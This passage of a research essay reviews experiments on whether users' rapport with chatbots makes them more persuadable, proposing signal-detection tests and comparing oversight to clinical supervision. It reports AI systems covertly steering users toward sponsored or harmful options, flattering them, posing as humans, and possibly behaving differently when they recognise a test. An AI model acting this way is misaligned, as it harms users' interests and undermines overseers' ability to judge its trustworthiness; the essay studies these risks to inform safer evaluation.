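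The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, but the second experiment suggested the same thing. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A bond might therefore make users more willing to do what a chatbot asks without making them more likely to believe it, and a questionnaire about beliefs would miss this.

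### Careful and superficial routes

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s, describes when liking a source should make people easier to persuade. "Elaboration" means thinking through the merits of an argument. People who are willing and able to do this take the central route, and any change of mind tends to last. People who lack the motivation or the knowledge take the peripheral route, in which they rely on superficial cues, such as whether the speaker seems expert or likeable. Their new opinions tend to fade sooner.

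A kidney specialist who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen would check the answer against what she knows about ACE inhibitors, and would reject a wrong one however charming the chatbot was. Tom cares just as much about his kidneys but lacks the knowledge to do this. His liking for the chatbot can influence him most on the questions where he is least likely to spot a mistake. His liking matters less when the chatbot recommends a pillow, because he will know within a week whether he is sleeping better.

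The model does not imply that warmth always makes a source more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues point out that people may think harder about a message framed around their own lives, which would make a good argument more persuasive and a bad one less so. People may also recognise praise as an attempt to win them over, and resist.

### A week with a hidden AI partner

Some fraudsters spend a great deal of money on the assumption that a bond makes people easier to persuade. In a romance-baiting scam, a gang spends weeks building an emotional bond with a victim by text message before steering them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such gangs, most of whom had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent worked on finding victims and winning their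 trust.

Gangs presumably pay for weeks of friendly conversation because it helps them, partly by filtering out poor targets. The workers drop people who keep expressing doubts, reply rarely or have little money, so those who eventually hear about the investment may have been unusually easy to persuade from the start.

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI system and the other was a person from the lead researcher's university who had received six hours of training. Both partners tried to build a platonic friendship through attention and emotional support. On the seventh day, each suggested that the participant install a harmless app.

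Of the 22 people who finished, 46 per cent did what the AI partner asked and 18 per cent did what the human partner asked. Participants also trusted the AI partner more overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would be rare if people trusted both partners equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and feeling connected (p = 0.020). The difference in how reliable the partner seemed could more easily have been chance (p = 0.076). One participant called the AI partner "a very good listener", and another said its company was "almost addictive".

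These results fit the susceptibility hypothesis, but the study was small. Another ten of the 32 people who enrolled had dropped out, for reasons such as lack of time. The percentages represent ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. Because everyone interacted with both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people complied with both. If all four also complied with the AI, six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If two of the four complied only with the human, the split was eight to two, and the probability rises to 11 per cent.

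The two requests also differed. The AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some people may have had more use for the first. Participants also typically sent the AI partner 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the bond from the effect of having talked more. The overall averages don't show whether the people who trusted the AI partner most were the ones who installed its app.

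More importantly, participants thought they had made a human friend. One of them briefly suspected an AI because the answers were so "nice and caring", but accepted the partner's explanation that he was typing between work projects. After learning the truth, this person wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." A user who knows she is talking to a chatbot may respond differently to the same kindness. Because the app was harmless, the experiment also can't show whether the participants who installed it would have taken bad advice as readily.

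### When a warmer assistant persuades less

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants knew they were talking to an AI assistant. The 407 people, all in the United Kingdom, read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. The assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks.

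Everyone received the same prepared arguments, but the team varied how the assistant presented them. Warm versions praised the participant's questions and used emojis. Tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The team measured persuasion by how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 0-100 scale. It measured reliance by whether they rejected the budget afterwards.

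Adding either warmth or tailoring alone to a neutral, untailored assistant made it about 7 points less persuasive. Adding both left it about as persuasive as before. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to people's own lives seem out of place unless the assistant is warm. The emojis may also have made the assistant look less competent, and the analogies, which added about 21 words unrelated to the budget, may have diluted its arguments. When the team adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant.

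The assistant's manner, friendly or not, made no detectable difference to how much people relied on it. Among people who had first approved the budget, as the experts recommended, 54 to 60 per cent (depending on the version of the assistant) rejected it after a few minutes with an assistant they had never used before. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it.

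### Why trust can predict persuasion when warmth does not raise it

People who trusted the assistant's competence more were also more persuaded by it and relied on it more. Yazan and colleagues tested whether warmth creates trust and trust then creates persuasion, a pattern statisticians call mediation.

Mediation needs two links, one from warmth to trust and another from trust to persuasion. Multiplying the strengths of the two links gives the indirect effect, so if one of them is close to zero, the indirect effect is too, however strong the other may be. In the experiment, the estimates (in standardised units) were roughly these:

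- Warm manner → emotional trust (0.01) → persuasion (−0.20)
- Warm manner → trust in competence (−0.03) → persuasion (0.20)
- Warm manner → persuasion by any other path (−0.15)

The product is −0.002 for the path through emotional trust and −0.005 for the path through competence. The total is −0.007, with an uncertainty range of −0.026 to 0.008. Warmth barely changed trust, so it couldn't have changed persuasion much through trust.

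The differences in trust came largely from the participants themselves. Frequent chatbot users and conscientious people trusted the assistant more, whichever version they had. Someone who uses chatbots every day may be inclined to trust any assistant and accept its arguments, with or without emojis. Participants also rated their trust after making their decisions, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because it had just convinced them. In either case, trust would predict persuasion even if warmth increased neither.

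The negative figure for emotional trust means that, among participants who thought the assistant equally competent, those who felt more emotional trust tended to be less persuaded. That is odd if bonds make people easier to persuade. Emotional trust did not significantly predict reliance. The persuasion result is only a correlation, but it suggests that a single measure of trust can hide opposite tendencies.

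The experiment is better evidence about the effects of emojis and compliments than about the effects of bonds. Half the participants finished the whole study in about 12 minutes or less, which is hardly enough time to form a bond. Participants rated even the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment didn't include a really cold one. The answer had no consequences for their own lives, and because the scenario had no correct answer, the results can't show whether anyone was misled.

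### What moves people in the largest experiments

Experiments on political persuasion are much larger, and in most of them facts did more than personal touches. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points.

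Personalising a model's arguments added only 0.4 points on average. The team tried giving the model a person's own account of their views, and training it on data about people's politics and demographics, but no method added more than a point. Of the other strategies, the closest to building rapport is probably deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judging and exchange personal experiences with voters. It did worse than the basic instruction.

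The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect much better. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation between the experiment's conditions. But models often became less accurate as they made more claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, fact-checking tools rated 62 per cent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

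Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They also wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the team limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

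The limit lowered people's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned from it by about 12 points each, and their ratings of how well it understood them by about 7. The team concludes that the limit mainly affected information, but because people also felt less understood, the experiment doesn't completely separate information from rapport. The human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or attentive listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts, which is consistent with the team's conclusion.

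People who respond to facts may not be weighing them carefully. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. A long list of facts may work partly as a superficial cue that the case must be strong.

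The AI's influence did not fade faster than the humans', though it should have if that were the whole explanation. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, nearly all of the influence had gone in both cases. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 per cent of its original size, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, about 5 per cent.

These experiments show that a chatbot can persuade people to accept false claims without any bond. They provide much less evidence about whether a bond would make this worse, because all the persuaders were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we know can be unusually effective, and that nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations with an AI strengthen its influence.

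### When people get to know the chatbot first

A few studies have let people get to know an AI system before an attempt to persuade them. In the shortest of these, Sasaki and Inaba (*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, 2025) asked 480 people in Japan to discuss healthy eating with a persuasive chatbot. In three of the four groups, a second AI agent, Yuu, joined the conversation as a fellow sceptic. Some participants had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu beforehand.

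When the AI agent Yuu switched to the persuader's view halfway through, participants who had chatted with Yuu beforehand moved 0.425 points further on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. They didn't rate the persuader as more convincing, so the chat may have influenced them through Yuu's example rather than the persuader's arguments. This is fairly direct evidence that a short, friendly chat with an AI agent can increase its influence.

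This finding has two qualifications. The friendly chat was about exercise, sleep or cleaning, whichever habit the participant had rated worst, so it may have made people want to improve their lives as well as making them like Yuu. Also, people who had chatted with Yuu and seen it persuaded did not move significantly further than people who had talked only to the persuader. When Yuu stayed sceptical after the friendly chat, participants moved less than those who had never met it, so a likeable companion might protect someone from a persuader as well as help the persuader.

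*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. How close participants felt to the model and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated conversations than on whether the model had any information about them. If familiarity alone makes a system seem more competent, that is some evidence against the tracking hypothesis, although participants may also have learned that the advice was useful. The trial tested over-reliance only once, after the last session, so it can't show whether reliance grew as people became closer to the model.

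In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the longest test. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid more than 3,000 American voters to use it for tasks such as planning trips. Over the first four weeks, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

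These eight weeks moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary version of the chatbot and then had one conversation with a different chatbot that argued openly against their views. That single conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Much of the difference arose because the chatbot often had no opportunity to persuade. Even after the team added features to encourage talk about economics, 40 per cent of the people assigned to secret persuasion never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the entire effect came from the other 60 per cent, it was still only about 0.06 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.60), a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The secret arguments were also brief, and the chatbot was supposed to make them only in passing.

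The same trial included a fairer test of a familiar chatbot. In the third week, participants discussed social media with it. Without telling them, the team had instructed it to be positive with some and balanced with others. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The unfamiliar chatbot had a larger effect when it later argued openly about basic income, but the topics and instructions differed too much for a fair comparison. All participants had used the familiar chatbot for the same length of time, so the trial can't show how much familiarity mattered.

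### One-off advice and a week of companionship

The results of Gressel and Yazan may be less contradictory than they seem. Yazan's participants judged an argument, while Gressel's decided whether to install an app as a small favour to someone who had been kind to them all week, which they could do without believing anything about the app. The petition experiments suggest that belief and action respond to different things. A bond might therefore make people much more likely to do what a chatbot asks, but only a little more likely to believe what it says. Medical advice falls between the two, because Tom has to believe that ibuprofen is safe before he will take it, but he may feel that questioning a friendly chatbot would be rude.

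A bond could also increase a chatbot's influence without making any single conversation more persuasive. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Velez and colleagues had trouble getting attention even from paid participants. Companion chatbots largely avoid this problem, because their users come back every evening and bring up their health, money and relationships themselves. If a bond doubles how often someone asks for advice, it could double the amount of bad advice they take, even if they are no more likely to follow it each time. Kirk's month-long trial gives some reason to doubt an effect that large, since the warm versions of the model raised self-reported reliance only slightly.

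On present evidence, a warm tone alone does not make a chatbot more persuasive in a single conversation, and may make it slightly less so. Whether weeks of companionship make people easier to persuade is still unknown. Gressel's result is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it can't settle the question because it is too small and depends too much on participants believing they had a human friend.

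The missing experiment would vary the length of the relationship and keep everything else the same. Some participants would talk to a chatbot for several weeks, others would meet it on the last day, and all would know it was an AI system. The chatbot would then give everyone the same advice on matters they could not easily check. Some of the advice would have to be wrong but harmless, because it would be no cause for concern if people only became more likely to accept good advice. Velez and colleagues kept more than 2,500 people in their trial for twelve weeks, so an experiment on this scale is feasible.

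## Tests that separate warranted trust from susceptibility

An experiment that mixed good advice with bad could show whether a bond with an AI system makes people better at telling the two apart or only more willing to accept both. Most chatbot studies use simpler measures such as trust, satisfaction or average performance, which can rise in either case.

### What ratings and averages hide

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. People who generally trusted chatbots scored better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out over the six questions, so trust seemed to make no difference to the overall score.

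Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether trust is warranted. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared people who chose an e-book through an ordinary search page with people who chose one with a chatbot's help. The chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience, even when the chatbot was secretly promoting sponsored titles, but they were no more confident that the book would suit them.

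Another problem is that average results depend on how often the advice is good, so researchers have to count responses to good and bad advice separately.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory does this with two rates. H is the share of good advice that a person accepts, and F is the share of bad advice that she accepts. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

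sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

A person with a d′ of 0 accepts good and bad advice equally often. A negative c means she leans towards accepting advice in general, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting it.

The table applies this to three invented cases. A decision is correct if the person accepts good advice or rejects bad advice.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions if 90% of advice is good | Correct decisions if 50% is good |
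|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bond | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Bond that carries information | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Bond that only raises acceptance | 84% | 48% | 1.04 | −0.47 | 81% | 68% |

The third person is no better than before at telling good advice from bad. She accepts nearly half of the bad advice, up from 30 per cent. But if her chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, she makes more correct decisions than anyone else in the table. Someone who accepted all the advice would do even better, making the correct decision 90 per cent of the time. At these rates, the third person makes more correct decisions than the second when more than 87.5 per cent of the advice is good. So if a bond only makes people credulous, the effect is hardest to detect when the chatbot is good, and users will find out only if the chatbot gets worse.

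Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equally serious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people check AI's work, shows that the best bias depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that taking bad medical advice does nine times as much harm as ignoring good advice. Out of 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them good, the third person wrongly accepts 4.8 and wrongly rejects 14.4, for a total harm of 4.8 × 9 + 14.4, or about 58. The total is 54 before the bond and 36 with the bond that carries information, so the credulous person now comes last.

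People can be sensitive to the quality of advice by judging each answer, as a kidney specialist could, or by knowing which adviser to believe. Suppose a woman asks 100 questions of each of two chatbots, one that is right 90 per cent of the time and one that is right 30 per cent of the time. She can't judge any single answer, but she accepts 80 per cent of the first chatbot's answers and 40 per cent of the second's. Overall, she accepts 70 per cent of the good advice and 45 per cent of the bad, which gives a d′ of 0.65, although her d′ for each chatbot alone is zero. Most people trust doctors in roughly this way, and the tracking hypothesis says a bond could help them do so. An experiment with a single chatbot of fixed quality would miss this kind of sensitivity.

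### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice call it appropriate reliance when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies that measured it from people's decisions. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, a measure with the weakness shown in the table. Thirteen counted cases where people accepted incorrect advice (over-reliance), but only eight counted cases where they rejected correct advice (under-reliance).

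About half used a newer pair of measures, for which people answer a question alone, see the AI's answer and then decide whether to change their own. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas, which in plain words are:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = refusals of the AI's wrong answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

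Where the person and the AI disagree in these ways, the first measure equals H and the second equals 1 − F. A bond that raised the first and lowered the second would probably have changed people's bias, while one that raised both would have made them more sensitive.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted 34 per cent of its correct advice and rejected 80 per cent of its incorrect advice. This gives a d′ of 0.43, which means they were bad at telling good advice from bad, and a c of 0.63, which means they tended to stick to their own answers. Because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, they would often have done better by following its advice more. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews,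 the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people alone were right 51 per cent of the time. Rapport that made those people more compliant would have improved their results without making their trust any more warranted.

These measures fit chatbots imperfectly because they compare a user's first answer with a second, and people often ask a chatbot when they don't have a first answer, as Tom did about ibuprofen. Researchers can instead randomly assign the chatbot to give good or bad advice and calculate H and F directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also notes that few studies follow reliance over time, which research on bonds would need to do.

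### Crossing warmth with accuracy

In the most direct test, some people use a warm chatbot and others a neutral one, and both chatbots give a mix of good and bad advice. If warmth only makes people more susceptible, those with the warm chatbot will accept more of both kinds. If people judge the advice by its quality, warmth will make little difference. The flood-barrier experiment could not test this because Yazan and colleagues deliberately used a budget question with no correct answer.

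*The Decision to Verify* did use this design. The neutral chatbot wrote the answers, and the warm chatbot then rewrote them with emojis and emotional words. The researchers made each rewrite open with "Amazing question!", so the two versions differed in manner but gave the same answer. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). It also nearly doubled the odds that they would agree with a right one, but this result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

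The two effects are almost the same size, although Yazan and colleagues stress the one on wrong answers because only that one was statistically significant. An equal rise in both is the pattern a change of bias would produce. Warmth had no significant effect on overall accuracy, as expected when half the answers are right and the gains offset the losses. This is the clearest support so far for the susceptibility hypothesis, though the evidence is statistically fragile.

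Participants could also look things up, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Eighty-two people used ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 used them for none. Whether someone checked depended far more on the person than on the chatbot's tone or accuracy.

The study took about 20 minutes on average, so it tested the effect of a friendly manner rather than a bond. People rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. A better version would let people use one chatbot for several weeks before it started giving bad advice. It would also need prepared answers, because training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, which would change warmth and accuracy at the same time.

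### Lowering the system's reliability

Warranted trust should fall when the system gets worse. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on their own, on subjects such as physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

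In one of the experiments, 203 students talked to an adviser that was either always right or always wrong on the first four questions. On the fifth, which the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence, the adviser argued for a wrong answer. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had always been right talked 67 per cent out of their correct answer, compared with 21 per cent for the one that had always been wrong. Among students who had no feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

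Liking followed a similar pattern. Only students who received feedback found the reliable adviser more likeable than the unreliable one. Liking is only part of a bond, but this is good evidence that liking can track reliability when somebody supplies the right answers, which nobody does for Tom.

The students without feedback showed some ability to tell right advice from wrong. When the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations, they accepted its answer 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.93 and a c of −0.41, close to the third row of the invented example. The right and wrong advice went to different students, so this is a comparison between groups. Students rejected about half of the wrong advice, but they didn't trust the adviser less afterwards.

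Their bias was the opposite of the one in Berger's data, perhaps partly because Berger's participants mostly saw a bare recommendation, while Jones's had to answer an argument. When Jones and colleagues showed other students only the adviser's answer, 17 per cent changed their minds on the last question, compared with 42 per cent of those who had the conversation.

The fall from always right to always wrong is much larger than any update is likely to cause. If a chatbot's accuracy dropped from 95 to 80 per cent, a user who checked ten of its answers would find at most one mistake 38 per cent of the time. Failing to notice this drop doesn't prove that a bond with the chatbot has impaired her judgment. Researchers should compare users with an ideal observer who has seen the same ten results, and count as susceptibility only the trust that the observer would have withdrawn. They should also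 allow time for a bond to form, since conversations in the first of these experiments lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

### Advice that serves someone else

Participants who found that Jones's adviser was usually wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. A competent system can still serve the interests of someone other than the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes a study in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently encouraged them to.

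In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 2,012 regular readers chose a book from a real catalogue, in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as "sponsored". When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent of people chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61 per cent did, and fewer than a quarter of those people noticed any steering. An advance warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the figure only to 56 per cent, which was not a significant change.

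This shows how easily a chatbot can serve a sponsor without losing its users' goodwill. It doesn't show that users were worse off, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were on average as good as the others. When people could choose between the book and a dollar, those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else.

A test for susceptibility has to make the option the AI's sponsor wants people to choose a bad one. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a test in which people with a financial or emotional problem had four options. One was the best, the others were harmful to different degrees, and the AI secretly promoted one of the harmful ones. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Puppet Master* that participants moved towards the harmful options.

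Shen's team had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with versions of an assistant that had either harmful or benevolent hidden aims. With a lonely user, for instance, the harmful aim might be to make the person dependent on the chatbot, and the benevolent aim to give support that preserved their independence. In the study, automated methods for spotting manipulative tactics did not predict how far people's beliefs moved, so a developer can't replace this kind of experiment by scanning transcripts for suspicious phrases.

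None of these experiments varied the bond. A new one could do so by introducing the assistant's hidden aim after one day for some people and after a month for others. The tracking hypothesis predicts that the bond will weaken once the assistant starts working against the user. The susceptibility hypothesis predicts that people who have known the assistant for a month will be more likely to follow its suggestions, whether harmful or helpful. A fair test would include a clue to the hidden aim, such as a cheaper flight further down the same list, because without one even vigilant users couldn't detect it.

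### Disagreeing with the user

Some people like a chatbot mainly because it approves of them. Across Jones's experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with winning participants over, though the researchers did not assign it at random.

People can sometimes use agreement to judge accuracy. In an earlier study discussed by Jones and colleagues, Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people could tell better advisers from worse ones without feedback, apparently by trusting those who confidently agreed with them. This works for people whose own answers are usually right, but someone who is usually wrong would learn to prefer the worst adviser. Jones's team removed this clue by choosing questions so that each participant was wrong about half of them and the adviser agreed with half of the participant's answers. That may be why their participants learned so little without feedback.

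To find out what a bond depends on, researchers could have a familiar chatbot agree with some users and contradict others. The chatbot would be right half the time in each group, and users would then learn the correct answer. If the bond tracks trustworthiness, Ana's will survive when her chatbot rightly contradicts her about ibuprofen, and will suffer when it agrees with one of her mistakes. If the bond depends on approval, the opposite will happen. The susceptibility hypothesis also predicts that the fonder users are of the chatbot, the more readily they will adopt its view when it contradicts them, whether it is right or wrong.

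A contradiction can sound cold, so the chatbot would have to stay equally warm throughout. Researchers should also measure the bond again a week later. An annoyed patient may think better of her therapist by the next session, but a rating taken right after the argument would make her annoyance look like a broken bond. The test also relies on telling users who was right, which seldom happens in ordinary life, so a bond that passed it might not survive an unresolved disagreement.

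### Comparing many systems

To test whether better-liked chatbots are also more accurate, researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to 30 chatbots and average the bond ratings for each, as they do when they compare therapists. They would measure accuracy separately, using questions like those users ask. Under the tracking hypothesis, the better-liked chatbots should be more accurate. Under the susceptibility hypothesis, users should accept more advice from the better-liked chatbots even where these are no more accurate.

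Kirk and colleagues have already scored 100 models on how much they seek a relationship with the user, but not on accuracy. Testing the same models for accuracy would take fairly little work and would show whether the ones that seek relationships are reliable. It would not show whether people bond more with reliable models.

The comparison includes only 30 chatbots, however many people take part, so a correlation of 0.3 between bond and accuracy would have a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.60. The true uncertainty would be larger, because several of the chatbots would probably share a developer or an underlying model. Even a clear correlation could arise because rich developers can afford to make their chatbots both accurate and charming, rather than because users notice accuracy.

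### Waiting for the outcome

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better just after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the subject was negative. It did not establish whether the benefit lasted. In Kirk's month-long trial, talking to a warm model made people feel better but led to no lasting gain in emotional health.

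A better test would measure results such as blood pressure, debts or exam marks some months after the advice. The people doing the measuring should not know which chatbot each participant used. If they also judge the advice, someone should first remove the greetings and emojis, which would reveal the warm version.

If rapport makes people susceptible to influence, those with a stronger bond should get better results from an accurate chatbot and worse results from an inaccurate one. The average effect across both groups could be zero, as it was for trust in *The Decision to Verify*, so researchers would have to vary accuracy and report the groups separately. If bonds track trustworthiness, people should also become less attached to the inaccurate chatbot as its advice fails, and the harm should be smaller.

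Such a trial would be slow and expensive. Blood pressure also depends on salt, exercise and what the doctor prescribes, so the effect of a chatbot's advice would be hard to detect without many participants. Participants the advice didn't help might drop out. By the time the results came in, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

### Giving people bad advice

Most of these tests require researchers to mislead people. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study involved some deception, and afterwards gave them the correct answer to every question. Holding a false belief about a physics puzzle for half an hour does little harm. A bad suggestion could matter more in Shen's study, where participants chose from topics that included loneliness and whether to start investing. They also received a full explanation at the end.

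Explaining the influence afterward may not undo it. When Salvi's participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who preferred keeping their book to receiving a dollar fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade. Most of those who kept their book may have wanted to read it, but the result doesn't show that people return to the choice they would have made without the chatbot's persuasion.

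Researchers can lower the risk by asking participants to advise an invented patient, though people may be less careful when their own health isn't at stake. They can also use the mistakes that chatbots make anyway, varying only the chatbot's manner, recording who accepts each wrong answer, and correcting it before anyone can act on it. Each correction would also teach participants how reliable the chatbot was, so they would get more feedback than ordinary users do.

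People who are deeply attached to a companion chatbot are the hardest to study ethically. They may be the most susceptible to its influence, and a test in which it deliberately gives them bad advice could hurt them badly. Evidence from such tests will therefore come mostly from healthy volunteers with weaker bonds, and may understate the danger for others.

### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test, for example because the question is unusually neat or the user has no history. If it is more careful or flatters the user less in these conversations, researchers will overestimate how trustworthy it is.

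How much this matters depends on the design. Yazan's team prepared the chatbot's first answers in advance, so the model could not change which of them were right. Jones's experiments used instructions stating that participants had agreed to be deceived. That is fine for studying how people respond to bad advice, but the experiments can't show whether the model would mislead anyone without being told to. Even with these instructions, the model sometimes conceded to the participant, and for the last experiment the team dropped the six questions on which it had done so most often.

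Comparing many systems is the test most vulnerable to unrealistic conditions, because it depends on measuring how accurate each system is in normal use. Researchers could take their questions from real conversations, with the users' consent, and keep the spelling mistakes and changes of subject. Better still, they could score the answers each system gave those users before anyone had planned a test.

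## What overseers can do, and their own exposure to rapport

Even a well-designed test covers one system at one time, so someone has to keep checking an AI system while people use it. Psychotherapists have faced a similar problem for decades. Patients can be fond of a therapist who is failing or exploiting them, so the profession has developed checks that do not depend on how patients feel.

### Checks from outside the relationship

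In clinical supervision, a therapist regularly discusses her cases with a senior colleague and sometimes plays recordings of them. The colleague has no bond with the patients and may question something the therapist has come to accept. Many countries require supervision during training, but the evidence that it helps patients is thin. Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, found 32 studies and could pool results from 13. Patients whose therapists had the supervision under study finished with symptoms 0.24 standard deviations milder than other patients, with a margin of error from zero to 0.48. Some of the comparison therapists had another kind of supervision, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

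Supervision improved the alliance by 1.12 standard deviations (0.21 to 2.03) compared with no supervision, though this estimate is based on only four comparisons. Supervision may do more for the alliance than for the patient's health. These trials can't show how often a supervisor stops a therapist from exploiting someone.

A supervisor depends partly on what the therapist tells her, and therapists are bad at noticing when patients are getting worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which therapists were asked which of their 550 patients would deteriorate. The therapists named three patients, but 40 deteriorated.

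Some clinics therefore use progress feedback, which in its more advanced form works like this:

1. The patient fills in a symptom questionnaire at each session.
2. A computer compares the score with the usual course of treatment among earlier patients.
3. If the symptoms are much worse than expected, the computer alerts the therapist that the patient is "not on track".
4. The therapist looks for the obstacle, ideally with a supervisor's help.

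In five early trials that *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* cites, 12 per cent of patients deteriorated with feedback and 20 per cent without it. Later estimates of the benefit are smaller. The most comprehensive meta-analysis that de Jong and colleagues review covers 58 studies and estimates the benefit at 0.15 standard deviations for all patients and 0.17 for those not on track. With a benefit of 0.15, about 56 in every 100 patients who had feedback would finish in better health than the average patient without it, compared with 50 if feedback had no effect.

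*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and Lucock, 2018) reports a large English trial of alerts combined with supervision, involving 2,233 National Health Service patients and 77 therapists. About half the therapists received alerts and prompts to discuss the flagged patients with a supervisor. Patients who had gone off track finished about one point lower on a 27-point depression scale (0.23 standard deviations) and 0.85 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale (0.19) if their therapist received alerts. Other studies that de Jong and colleagues cite found no benefit from alerts alone, and suggest that an alert can demoralise a therapist who has no instructions for dealing with the problem. Feedback has also failed to help some very severely ill patients, and may have harmed a few.

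The therapeutic alliance would be a poor warning sign that a patient is going off track. *Why do patients go off track?* found that suicidal thoughts, low motivation and upsetting life events helped predict which patients would, but the alliance did not.

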